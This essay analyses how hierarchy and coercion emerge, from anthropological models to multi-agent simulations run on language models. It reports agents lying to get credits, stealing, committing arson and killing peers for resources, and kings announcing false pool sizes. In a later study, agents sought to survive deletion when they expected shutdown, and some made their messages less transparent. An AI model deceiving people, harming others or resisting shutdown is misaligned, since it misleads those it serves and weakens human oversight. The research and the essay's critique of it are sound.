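The agents in Powers and Lehmann's model inherit their tolerance and do not reason about whether to leave. *EOS project modelling Upper Palaeolithic social change* (Doran, Palmer and colleagues, 1994) describes an earlier model in which agents do more reasoning. It is a computer version of the archaeologist Paul Mellars's theory about how societies in southwestern France became more complex during the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. The model uses methods from distributed artificial intelligence, the study of how several programs can solve problems together, to include cognitive factors such as what agents believe about their surroundings and what they plan to do.

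Mellars linked the growth of complexity to the region's rich and concentrated food resources. Concentrated food could encourage hierarchy in more than one way, depending on people's plans and beliefs. It brings people together, which gives them more to coordinate and makes it easier for one person to recruit the others for a joint plan. It also gives them a reason to stay, because there is less to eat elsewhere. An agent that doesn't know what lies beyond its valley may stay even when it would do better elsewhere, so a false belief can keep followers with a leader as effectively as a surrounding desert can.

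### Exit, a condition missing from the usual four

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro made the difficulty of leaving central to his explanation of how states began. *The Circumscription Theory* divides theories of the state into voluntaristic ones, in which people unite peacefully, and coercive ones, including his own. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), he argued that war produced states where geography had trapped the losers, a situation he called *circumscription*.

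He mainly contrasts coastal Peru with the Amazon basin. Farmers in Peru lived in narrow valleys surrounded by desert, mountains and sea. As the population grew, villages fought over land, and a defeated village had nowhere to go, so it stayed and paid tribute to the winner. In the Amazon basin, a defeated village could move and clear new land in the forest. Early states arose in the Peruvian valleys but much less readily in the Amazon. Powers and Lehmann cite both cases to support their model, along with ancient Egypt, where deserts on either side of the Nile made it very hard for farmers to leave.

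*Exit* is an agent's ability to leave a group or a leader without losing too much. It doesn't follow from any of the four usual conditions. Two groups can have the same shared goal, inequality and means of communication, and no outside authority, yet one can have a far greedier leader because its members can't leave. The simulations of contests and tribute in the previous sections mostly left out exit without listing its absence as a condition. For example, Axelrod's ten agents can never leave their circle, so a poor agent next to a rich one stays there for 1,000 years.

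In the model of paid leadership, suppose each of the 20 members could leave and earn 0.6 per round in another group. The leader can then tax them at no more than 20%, which leaves them exactly 0.6. If moving costs the equivalent of 0.4 per round, leaving is worth only 0.2, and the leader can raise the tax to 40%. This increases the leader's earnings from 7 to 15 per round, even though the leader is no stronger or more useful than before.

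However, a lack of exit doesn't produce a hierarchy by itself. A group of equals in a closed valley may stay equal, since being trapped doesn't give any of them a reason to obey. Gibson (2012), in *Carneiro's Social Circumscription Theory*, calls circumscription "necessary but not sufficient". Even "necessary" is too strong for hierarchy in general, because leaders also appeared in Powers and Lehmann's model when moving was free, though they kept less.

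### How subordinates dominate a leader

Followers who can't leave may still be able to resist together. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm used collective resistance to explain why people in many small societies of a few dozen to a few hundred live more or less as political equals, while chimpanzees, gorillas, and people in kingdoms and states have clear dominance hierarchies.

Anthropologists had mostly explained this equality by circumstances. For example, nomads can't accumulate much property, and the membership of their bands keeps changing, which makes it hard for anyone to build authority. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, objected that equality also exists in many other settings, so no one set of circumstances could account for it. He argued that members of these societies create equality deliberately, by dominating anyone who tries to dominate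 them, an arrangement he called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*.

Their methods range from criticism and ridicule to disobedience, desertion and killing. Boehm's article, as excerpted by P2P Foundation, reports that a !Kung community in southern Africa may execute extremely aggressive men, and that the Yaruro in South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders. The Iliaura in Australia handed a quarrelsome man over to another group's vengeance party. Among the Hadza in East Africa, one person can kill a would-be ruler in secret at little risk, so even a very strong man has to worry about much weaker people.

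A reverse dominance hierarchy therefore involves a good deal of coercion. Boehm describes the whole community as a political coalition that watches individuals and is ready to use force against those who exploit others. Unlike in Axelrod's world, the threats come from the group as a whole. A would-be chief holds back because of what everyone else might do, and if the threat works, an observer may see a peaceful group with no leader.

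Boehm's examples show that followers can combine against a leader, but it is harder to tell how much of the equality this explains. Nomads can also walk away from a bully, and they lose little by leaving. A band might look equally egalitarian whether its members regularly leave or regularly threaten the strong. The settled gardeners on Boehm's list are more informative, because they would lose their gardens by moving.

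### When alliances level a hierarchy

Boehm's explanation requires people to disapprove of bossy behaviour and act on it. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, looked for conditions under which equality can arise among individuals who have no such principle and simply compete. Each member of a group has a fighting ability, which the program draws at random between 0 and 10, and an *affinity* for every other member, which starts at 0. The same sequence then repeats:

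1. Two members get into a conflict.
2. Each of the others notices with a probability of 50%.
3. An onlooker considers one of the two, picked at random, and may help. The chance is 5% if its affinity for that member is 0, and it rises or falls with affinity. If the onlooker doesn't help, it considers the other one.
4. The two sides fight. Affinity rises by 1 between members who win together and by 0.5 between members who lose together. It falls by 0.5 between opponents.

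All affinities also fade toward 0 over time. The strength of a side is its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number:

$$S = \bar{s}\,n^2$$

A side wins with a probability equal to its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. Suppose a strong member with an ability of 10 fights weaker ones with an ability of 3 each. It beats a single opponent 77% of the time. Three together have a strength of 27, which is their ability of 3 multiplied by the square of their number, so it beats them only 27% of the time. If strengths added up instead, the three would have a strength of 9 and the strong member would win slightly more than half its fights.

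Alliances tend to appear suddenly once the conditions are right. At the start, a fight in a group of 20 attracts about 0.9 helpers on average. These first acts of help can lead to an alliance if the same members help each other again before their affinity fades, because each repetition makes further help more likely. Ranks in Bonabeau's model depend on a similar balance between repetition and forgetting. Gavrilets and colleagues found that a small increase in group size, in the chance of noticing a conflict or in the readiness to help could take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always supported each other. Slower forgetting had the same effect.

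A group whose members form alliances can still be as unequal as a hierarchy of individuals. Within an alliance, the weak do about as well as the strong, but a large alliance may win most of its fights against a small one, and some members of the group may have no allies.

Equality requires a single alliance that includes everybody. Such an alliance formed in simulations by Gavrilets and colleagues when members died and newcomers inherited the friendships and enmities of a parent or role model. Members of the largest alliance won more fights and therefore had more successors, who joined the same alliance. Within several generations it could absorb the whole group, and differences in success became small even though members still differed widely in fighting ability. Without this inheritance, deaths kept breaking up alliances, and a few small ones coexisted.

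A group-wide alliance can also break up from within. In some runs, the largest alliance stayed fairly stable as long as at least one member of the group was outside it, because fights against outsiders strengthened the ties within. Once everybody had joined, the members could only fight each other, and the alliance soon fell apart. Gavrilets and colleagues calculate that equality can't last unless the average of the four changes in affinity is positive (the change between opponents counts twice, once for each direction). With the numbers above, the average is 0.125, but this depends on members staying loyal after a defeat. If losing together reduced affinity by 0.5 instead of raising it, the average would be −0.125, and the group-wide alliance would break up.

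The effect of group size is uncertain. In the model, larger groups form alliances more easily and keep them more reliably. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* argues instead that egalitarian groups have a maximum size, because they depend on face-to-face contact and human brains can keep track of only so many people. The two probably disagree because Gavrilets and colleagues set the chance of noticing a conflict at 50% in groups of every size. In a village of 1,000, few people would see half of all quarrels, so larger groups would lose their advantage unless they had some way to spread the news.

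Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that hierarchy could have returned when new technology made control of weapons, food and information more important than the number of allies. If weapons raised the strong member's ability in the example from 10 to 100, it would beat the three weaker ones 79% of the time, and they would need at least six fighters for a better than even chance. Such advantages could also make numbers matter less in general, so that the square in the formula no longer applied.

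### What decides whether communication helps the leader or the followers

Communication can help agents establish a leader or combine against one, so more of it doesn't automatically lead to more or less hierarchy. In Hooper and colleagues' model, followers have to agree on a leader and compare the taxes that candidates would charge. In *From disorganized equality to efficient hierarchy*, some agents become leaders because others listen to them more. But subordinates also need news of conflicts and calls for help to form an alliance.

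The outcome of a dispute depends heavily on what onlookers do. In Axelrod's clusters, fully loyal members stay neutral when two of their own fight, which protects the strongest. In the alliance model, an onlooker equally attached to both sides helps whichever one it considers first, so any dispute draws in many others and the personal strength of the two who started it matters much less. A strong leader therefore has good reason to want disputes kept private.

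Resistance also has a free-rider problem. Everybody gains when the group brings down a greedy leader, but the first to challenge it takes the greatest risk. In the example with abilities of 10 and 3, a lone challenger wins 23% of the time, while ten challengers acting together win 97% of the time. Subordinates who can talk to each other can agree to act at the same moment, so nobody has to go first. Gavrilets and colleagues leave this problem out, because their agents help without considering the cost or the chance of winning.

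The leader can use the same means to organise supporters. Boehm notes that a whole community can easily kill a would-be ruler who has no bodyguards or loyal police force. Suppose that a leader with an ability of 10 in a group of 20 has recruited five guards with an ability of 3 each. By the alliance model's formula, their combined strength is 150. If three of the other fourteen members attack, they win 15% of the time, but all fourteen attacking together win 80% of the time. A leader with guards is safe only as long as the other members can't organise, so it matters a great deal whether they can talk to each other without going through the leader.

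## What language-model agents do when no one rules them

The agents in the models of tribute, paid leadership and alliances react to a stronger agent as their programmers specified. Nobody writes such reactions for language-model agents, so an experimenter can put them in a world without a ruler and see whether they fight, submit or organise. But the experimenter still writes the prompt and the program that turns each answer into a change in the world, and either can affect the outcome more than the agents' choices do.

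### Nine agents and a sovereign

Hobbes described life without government as a war of all against all, which people escape by submitting to a sovereign. *Artificial Leviathan* tests this idea in a 2024 simulation. Its nine agents run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model much weaker than current ones. Each starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it can farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away, though no agent ever chose to give.

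When A tries to rob B, B either resists or concedes. If B resists, A's chance of winning follows Bonabeau's formula with $\eta = 1$, except that strength stays fixed and differs little between agents. The program draws each agent's strength from a bell curve around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent with a strength of 0.9 beats one with a strength of 0.5 only 60% of the time.

If B concedes, the program records A as B's superior, and three rules apply from then on:

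- A can take any amount of B's food or land, and B can't refuse.
- B can't leave A or submit to anyone else.
- If A later concedes to C, then C becomes the superior of both A and B.

All four runs with the standard settings ended with one agent as sovereign over the other eight. This took 21 days in the run that the paper describes day by day. The researchers also varied the settings and compared the agents' behaviour before and after a sovereign emerged, across 85 runs.

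| Share of all actions | Before the sovereign | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the target resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trade offers that the target accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The rules made a single sovereign likely from the start, so this result supports Hobbes less strongly than it seems to. Each time an independent agent concedes, the number of independent agents permanently falls by one, so eight concessions leave one sovereign among nine agents. Before the sovereign emerged, targets resisted about four robberies in five. Even if they had conceded only one time in ten, eight concessions would have taken an average of 80 robberies between independent agents. In Bonabeau's model, an agent can recover from a defeat as its effects fade, while here one concession binds an agent for good.

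The rules also explain some of the peace. Subordinates can't resist their superior, so resisted robberies had to become rarer. Superiors read in their prompt that robbing their subordinates brings no fame, which removes one of the main reasons to rob them. Subordinates read that their superior will punish anyone who robs them, although none of the four actions is a punishment. Agents offered trades more often but accepted about 30% of them, down from 33%, so there is little sign that they trusted each other more.

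Food isn't especially scarce either. A day's farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with 10 units of land therefore harvests 5 units of food on average, five times what it eats, so it has little need to rob to survive. But according to the prompt, farming won't improve an agent's social position, and a successful robbery often will.

Memory had one of the clearest effects of the settings that the researchers varied. Agents normally remember the last 30 events they took part in. When they remembered only one day, a sovereign took more than 90 days on average to emerge. The researchers argue that agents with short memories forget their defeats and keep fighting. This is plausible, but the prompt itself includes an instruction to concede only after losing many times to the same robber, which agents can't follow if they forget their losses.

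The other influential setting was top-p, which restricts a language model to its more probable words. With top-p at 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted. Near 1, some replied "party" or "inherit", which were not available actions. The standard setting was 1, so submission in this world may have started with low-probability answers that the program then made permanent.

Changing the number of agents to 5 or 15 made little difference, and neither did changing their aggressiveness or covetousness, which the prompt gives as numbers. The researchers take this as a sign that the result is robust, but the model may have made little use of the trait values. The prompt gives covetousness a range of 1.1 to 1.6, while the published settings draw it from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. If those settings are correct, about 96% of agents received a value outside the stated range.

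### Five towns with the same laws

Later experiments, such as Project Sid (2024), gave agents more ways to organise. The start-up Altera put large groups of language-model agents into Minecraft, where they took on specialised roles and spread a religion. They also paid taxes and voted on changes to them, but Altera had supplied the tax law and told certain agents to campaign for or against it. The experiment is better evidence of how agents behave under institutions they are given than of whether they create their own.

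Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, left more to the agents and ran their simulation for much longer. They work for Emergence AI, an enterprise AI start-up (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*) that sells agent software. They argue that businesses need to test whole groups of agents over long periods, and they offer the company's platform as one way to do this, so the company has a commercial interest in the findings.

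Each simulated town has ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which are functions that let an agent move, talk, publish, vote, punch, steal or set fire to a building. Five towns ran for 15 days. Four used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. These are mostly cheap, fast versions, and the developers' strongest models might behave differently.

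Staying alive requires some cooperation. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies only if its energy reaches zero or the other agents vote to remove it; punches don't kill. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with 3 and earns more by presenting its achievements at regular contests, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also steal credits or receive them as gifts.

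Violence, theft and arson are illegal, but the program doesn't punish them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to 10 credits, and anyone nearby knows who did it. A fire closes a building for four hours. A victim can file a complaint at the police station or propose a penalty at the town hall, where a proposal passes only if 70% of all agents support it. A thief with three allies can therefore block any penalty in a town of ten. No agent rules the town, but if a proposal passes, a separate administrator program carries it out and no agent can resist.

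The results differed greatly. The crime figures for Gemini come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's announcement of the study, and those for Grok come from Angelo.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Votes on proposals | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, mostly in favour | 12 |
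| Mixed | 3 | 237 | The most of any town, about evenly split | 15 |
| Grok | 0, all dead within four days | 180 | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | None | 0 |

Crime alone did not determine whether a town survived. The Gemini town had the most crimes but lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini town had hardly any crimes and died out. The GPT-5-mini agents may have starved because they didn't organise the grants that pay for energy. They also cast no votes, even when proposals were waiting.

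Most of the crimes also involved force without coercion, because a thief doesn't need the victim to agree to anything. But the log of the Grok town contains a threat. On the first day, an agent called Flora stole credits from one called Anchor, and Anchor told Flora to return double the amount or face a bounty. This was attempted coercion, because Anchor attached a penalty to refusal.

Almost all attempts to buy support failed. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote deals and no completed bribes. Some promised payments never arrived, some agents voted the other way, and some recipients returned the money. Hobbes identified this problem with bargains that nobody enforces, although careless or forgetful agents could produce the same pattern.

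### Coercion in the most peaceful town

The Claude town adopted twelve measures on its first day. One was an "inaction tax", which took credits from agents that contributed too little. This tax is coercive by the definition used here, because an idle agent would keep its credits if left alone, it is threatened with losing them unless it works, and the administrator can always collect them. The town had no crime, but it quickly set up an institution that could coerce its members. Akkil and colleagues report that the tax came into force, but not how much anyone paid.

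The idea for the tax probably came from the prompt, although the agents decided whether to adopt it. Flora, the agent that proposed the tax, had the role of "resource strategist". Its instructions were to propose taxes and penalties, with the ultimate aim of "an economy where doing nothing is expensive".

Some agents in this town also lied. Akkil and colleagues used another model to look for lies in the agents' messages, then checked its findings against the record of each agent's credits. They confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which Claude agents claimed to have no credits and begged for some while holding unspent ones. A false plea for help counts as manipulation because it puts pressure on others without threatening them.

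The study's eleven measures cover matters such as crime, voting, friendships and inequality, but none shows whether a town had a leader whose proposals the others regularly followed. The 98% approval rate could mean that the Claude agents deferred to a few prominent members or approved nearly everything from anyone. The published logs should make it possible to find out, by counting whose proposals passed and who changed their vote after whom.

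### What changed in the mixed town

In the mixed town, three agents used Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences. The third committed only three, so the model was not the only influence. (The records are not entirely consistent, since the paper gives Flora's fires as 28 in one place and 56 in another.)

Some models behaved differently in the mixed town. Offences made up 4.6% of all actions in the Grok town but 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents. Another possible explanation is that Grok agents fight mainly when other Grok agents fight back. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. In the mixed town, Blackbox still ran on Grok but Anchor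 ran on Gemini.

A Claude agent called Kade changed in the other direction. It committed no offences in the Claude town. In the mixed town, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", in which an agent adopts some of the norms of those around it. But three acts of retaliation are weak evidence for that, because nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, and Kade might have retaliated there too if someone had.

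Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The deaths of seven of the ten agents may be enough to explain this, though Akkil and colleagues suggest it could reflect growing restraint.

### A second study with false alarms

In September 2026, Emergence AI released a second study, Emergence World 2, which ran for 16 days in seven identical towns. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the researchers staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns to test the agents' responses. In one case, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. When agents believed humans might shut down the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

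The vote resembles the sanctions in Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchies. But the threat of sanctions restrains bullies only if the group can tell who they are. If false accusations also lead to executions, behaving well offers little protection, and an agent that is good at spreading rumours can turn the group against its rivals.

The Grok town again ended on the fourth day because its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация* ("A new worrying simulation") on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and systems from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The GPT-5.5 agents gradually shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while the Gemini agents became wordy and full of jargon. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, sees clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent. But the shorter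 messages might be shorthand, and wordier messages are weak evidence of an attempt to hide something.

### Why the conditions are not sufficient

The four single-model towns in the first study had the same map, rules, roles and starting resources. The Claude town had no violence and the GPT-5-mini agents did not vote, so those shared conditions are not sufficient for violence or for self-government. Any list of conditions that is sufficient for either outcome has to include something about the model.

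The company says it ran each configuration "several times" with similar overall results, but it doesn't say how many times, and all the detailed figures come from one run per town. As in Civ50, copies of one model are not independent tests. Chance is still a poor explanation for a difference between 0 and 683 crimes, especially if other runs looked similar, but a much better one for smaller differences, such as 12 new constitutional articles in one town and 15 in another. For Emergence World 2, Barkley gives neither the number of runs nor the crimes and votes for each model.

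The test also covers only one combination of the four conditions. All agents started with equal credits, and their only common goal was to thrive, which left plenty of room for conflict. A leader emerged within minutes in Civ50, where the shared goal was much clearer, but the model and the world were also different. Agents in the towns could talk and had no reliable police, and these two conditions were not enough to produce violence or government. The results don't settle what would happen if one agent started with 30 credits while the others had 3, or if the program automatically fined every thief.

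### Experiments that change one condition

To isolate the effect of a condition, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the model the same. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this for communication, using a simulation it introduced called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the fish left after the catch double, up to that limit, so the agents can catch 50 tons a month (10 tons each) forever. If they catch 80 tons, only 40 remain at the start of the next month, and if they carry on like this the stock collapses.

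In GovSim, most models overfished and destroyed the stock, and even the best survived in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was critical to the successes because it let agents agree on limits. A group can therefore manage a shared resource by discussion, without a ruler who sets quotas. In Civ50, by contrast, communication gave the agents a way to find a leader. However, GovSim measures whether the resource lasts, and a group could preserve its fish just as well by obeying one dominant agent.

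In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami varied scarcity in a Sugarscape-style simulation. Agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather resources, share them, reproduce or attack each other. When resources were plentiful, agents often shared and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked in over 80% of cases. Several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, killed other agents for their resources, although the researchers had not told the agents to try to survive.

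This is better evidence about scarcity than *Artificial Leviathan*, where agents could live comfortably by farming. The same model became much more violent when food ran short, so violence depends on the environment as well as the model. But scarcity is different from inequality, since a famine can leave everyone equally hungry. Killing for food is also force without coercion, as in the two-tribe version of Sugarscape, so even very high attack rates don't amount to a hierarchy.

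### Whether the agents are acting out a story

All these experiments face the objection that the agents may be repeating what people have written about such situations. A large language model's training text almost certainly includes Hobbes's *Leviathan*, many summaries of it, and novels in which survivors of a disaster fight until a strongman takes over. If an experiment resembles the beginning of such a story, the model can continue it. The result would then resemble Hobbes's theory because the theory helped to produce it, and would be no evidence that the theory is true.

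The prompt can make the story easy to recognise. In *Artificial Leviathan*, it contains terms central to Hobbes, such as "commonwealth", "glory" and "violent death". It also includes the sentence "You're not restrained by any ethical considerations."

Emergence World gives similar cues. The agents have a need called "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, while adding that violence is criminal. Anchor's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", and its instructions mention physical confrontations. Blackbox's role is to gather secrets and take what it can. These two agents had the first fight in the Grok town. The prompt also tells each agent which model it runs on, so a Grok agent might behave the way people online say Grok behaves. An easy test would be to leave out the model's name.

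In *Artificial Leviathan*, a sovereign took several times longer to emerge when agents had very short memories. This suggests that the agents were responding to their experience, since a mere recital would not depend on the details of the simulation. But the prompt told them to base their decision on past defeats, which weakens this evidence, because an agent following a script could also wait until it remembered such defeats before acting. The evidence would be more convincing if memory still affected the result after the researchers removed that instruction.

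De Marzo and colleagues asked agents to choose between "k" and "z", so the agents could not have chosen a letter by following a story about politics. An experimenter could rerun *Artificial Leviathan* with meaningless labels in place of "rob" and "concede", describing only how each action changes the agents' resources. If a sovereign still emerged at the same rate, Hobbes's vocabulary would not be the cause. The experimenter would still need to test the effect of permanent submission separately, by letting subordinates leave.

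The best reply to this objection is that the models behaved differently. All four models in Emergence World learned from large amounts of similar human text, and their agents received the same roles and the same hints about punching. Claude agents whose role was to "manufacture productive conflict" did so without committing a crime, so neither the stories nor the hints are enough to cause violence. But a similar objection applies to the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model how to behave. Claude's developer may have trained it more thoroughly to avoid violence. If so, the differences between the towns reflect companies' training methods more than the conditions for social order.

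The objection is very serious for someone who wants to learn how human states began. It matters less to someone who plans to run thousands of agents, because theft is a problem for them even if the agents learned it from stories about thieves. They still need to know the cause to prevent it. If a few words in a prompt trigger the behaviour, changing them may stop it, but if scarcity triggers it however the prompt is worded, the operator has to change how the agents get their resources.

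Researchers who want to use such simulations as evidence about people must also show that the agents behave like people. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg reviewed this kind of research and found that many studies relied on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour seemed believable, and that even the most rigorous checks fell short. Believability is an especially poor test for a language model, because its training prepares it to write a believable next line.

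Claims about what the agents did are easier to check. When Akkil and colleagues compared the statements their classifier had flagged as lies with the towns' records, they could confirm only 12 of 28 cases in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. The classifier had sometimes counted a true complaint about theft as a lie. Other cases could not be verified because they concerned things that left no trace in the program, such as a claim to have rewritten the credit records, which no tool allowed the agents to do. A researcher looking for leaders or threats would also need to compare what agents say with the records, since an agent that announces it is in charge may have no followers.

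## Whether agents placed above others coerce them

None of the agents in the five towns started above the rest, so those runs could show whether a hierarchy arises, but not whether it leads to coercion once it exists. Either can occur without the other. Ada led most of a colony without any reported threats, and some agents in Emergence World stole without leading anyone. To study coercion separately, an experimenter can assign ranks at the start and compare how the same model behaves with and without power over others.

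### Bosses, kings and a shared pool

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a language model draw money from a shared pool of $120, following an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with human volunteers in 2011. The game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30. It earns a third of what it takes, plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is gone for good.

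If all four agents take $15, they leave $60, the pool refills, and each earns $20 per round. An agent that takes one dollar more gains about 33 cents but loses 25 cents from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of about 8 cents. Each of the other three loses 25 cents.

Borah compared this game with three unequal versions. In the first, a boss moves last and sees what each of the three workers took, but has the same $30 limit. In the second, a king moves last and can take everything the three peasants leave in the pool. In the third, the king first announces the size of the pool, and the peasants see only that figure. Eleven models played each game five times.

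| Game | Most the last mover can take | Runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal citizens | – | 52 of 55 |
| Boss and workers | $30 | 36 of 55 |
| King and peasants | Everything left | 15 of 55 |
| King who announces the size of the pool | Everything left | 7 of 55 |

The boss's only advantages are information and the last move. Six of the eleven models still kept the pool going in every run, but a pool can last while one agent takes far more than the others. With GPT-5, the boss took about $30 per round and each worker took about $9. The total, about $57, lets the pool refill. The boss earned about $26 per round and each worker about $19.

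Kings did much more damage. Seven models lost the pool in every run, six of them within about two rounds. Many of these kings also greatly reduced their own earnings. GPT-4o-mini's king took about $73 in the first round, which earned it about $25 and ended the game. In the game with equal citizens, each GPT-4o-mini agent earned about $258.

GPT-4o-mini could identify a sustainable amount to take, and did so in all 50 questions when Borah tested it separately. The prompt may have encouraged short-sightedness, because it gives a formula only for the current month's payoff, which always rises with the amount taken. But equal citizens were given the same formula and mostly limited how much they took.

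Borah also replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" for two models, to check whether they were acting out stories about greedy kings. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed almost immediately and GPT-4o's still lasted all 12 rounds, so the king's powers mattered more than its title, at least for these two models.

When kings could announce the size of the pool, they gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models that Borah analysed most closely. The prompt told the king that the figure didn't have to be true, which makes this weaker evidence of dishonesty. In these six models, the announcements increased the king's share but did not make the pool collapse detectably sooner.

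Borah concludes that GPT-4o behaved most like people, because its king took $17.40 in the first round and human kings took $18.16 on average. However, the humans played only one round and held back even though they had no later rounds to consider, while GPT-4o's king had eleven more to play. In the last round, which is a fairer comparison, GPT-4o's king took about $75.

The five runs per model are also not independent tests, because Borah used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly deterministic, and some models produced the same result five times. All four agents are copies of one model, so when the king is greedy, the peasants usually are too. For example, o4-mini's peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, so its king did not cause the collapse alone.

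Gemini 3.1 Flash reversed the usual pattern. Its peasants also took more than an equal share in every round, but its king did so in only one of twelve rounds, and the pool survived. Moving last gives the king the final decision, but it also lets the peasants take their money first, so the king must either take less or exhaust the pool.

### Why taking more is not yet coercion

A king that empties the pool exploits the peasants, because it gains at their expense. But it does not coerce them, because coercion works by threatening an agent that can still comply or refuse. The king decides after the peasants have already moved, and it can't make a demand because the agents can't send each other messages.

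This would change if the king could tell the peasants before they moved, "Take no more than $9 each, or I will empty the pool." But the threat would be hard to believe. If the peasants defied it and took $12 each, $84 would remain. The king could earn $28 by taking all of it, or about $22 by taking $15. Emptying the pool would gain the king about $6 in that round and cost it everything it could have earned later. In the last round the king has no later earnings to lose, so it does best by emptying the pool whether or not the peasants obeyed, and they would gain nothing by obeying.

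Axelrod avoided this difficulty in the tribute model by making agents always attack after a refusal. A king without such a rule would need a smaller punishment that it could repeat, such as taking an extra $10 after each act of defiance. Borah's game allows this, but the king cannot announce it. Over several rounds, peasants might still learn to take less after a king that punishes them. This would be dominance of the kind seen in Chicken, at least until the peasants worked out that taking more led to the punishment.

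### Obedience without a threat

A leader has little need for threats if agents obey it because of its rank. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested whether agents do this when asked for things a model ought to refuse. They gave two agents roles of unequal status, drawn from 14 pairs such as principal and teacher or bishop and priest. One agent then made the request, and GPT-5 judged whether the other complied.

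| Model | Complied with a lower-status agent | Complied with a higher-status agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models complied more often with a superior, but they still refused about nine requests in ten. Rank makes obedience somewhat more likely. Science News' August 2026 article on the study, *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, is less accurate when it opens by claiming that AI agents "seem to obey authority". Some of the requests were also mild, such as asking for a dirty joke.

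The differences are small enough for measurement errors to matter. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-5 judge in only about 80% of cases. Random mistakes would affect both columns alike, but the judge could probably tell from the conversation who outranked whom, and this may have influenced its verdicts. The paper also gives two different gaps for Llama 3.1 70B, 2.1 points in one table and 1.1 in another.

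Larger models tended to be less sensitive to rank. The gap between ranks was 3.3 points for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and disappeared for one with 24 billion. Instructions also reduced this sensitivity in GPT-5, which complied with less than 0.5% of requests from either rank when its prompt described the effect and told it not to show it. The same instruction made much less difference to the smaller open models.

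The requester never says that it will punish a refusal, so none of this is coercion on the narrow definition. An agent playing a teacher might still expect an angry principal to punish it, because people often expect that. Science News quotes Vijjini's explanation that the models copy the dynamics of human conversations. They could be copying the fear behind the obedience, or only the obedient words. An experiment could test this by telling the teacher that the principal retires tomorrow and has no influence over its job. If the teacher complied just as often, expected punishment would be an unlikely cause.

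In a Columbia University master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) found a larger effect in a harmless task. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rated the sentiment of a film review, saw each other's ratings, and could then revise their own. When the prompt introduced one as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee", the junior moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. Because the two had identical abilities, the titles alone produced the difference.

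The titles mattered less when the models differed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, moved toward GPT-4.1 nano's rating in 78% of trials, whichever model was senior. Barkett takes this as a sign that capability outweighs status. But GPT-3.5 Turbo may change its answers easily regardless of its partner. Pairing it with a weaker model would help separate these explanations.

### A manager whose subordinate refuses

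*Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* examines what a model does when another agent will not cooperate. The study is a preprint from Compassion in Machine Learning, which summarised it in a forum post in August 2026, so the results deserve more caution than those of a peer-reviewed paper.

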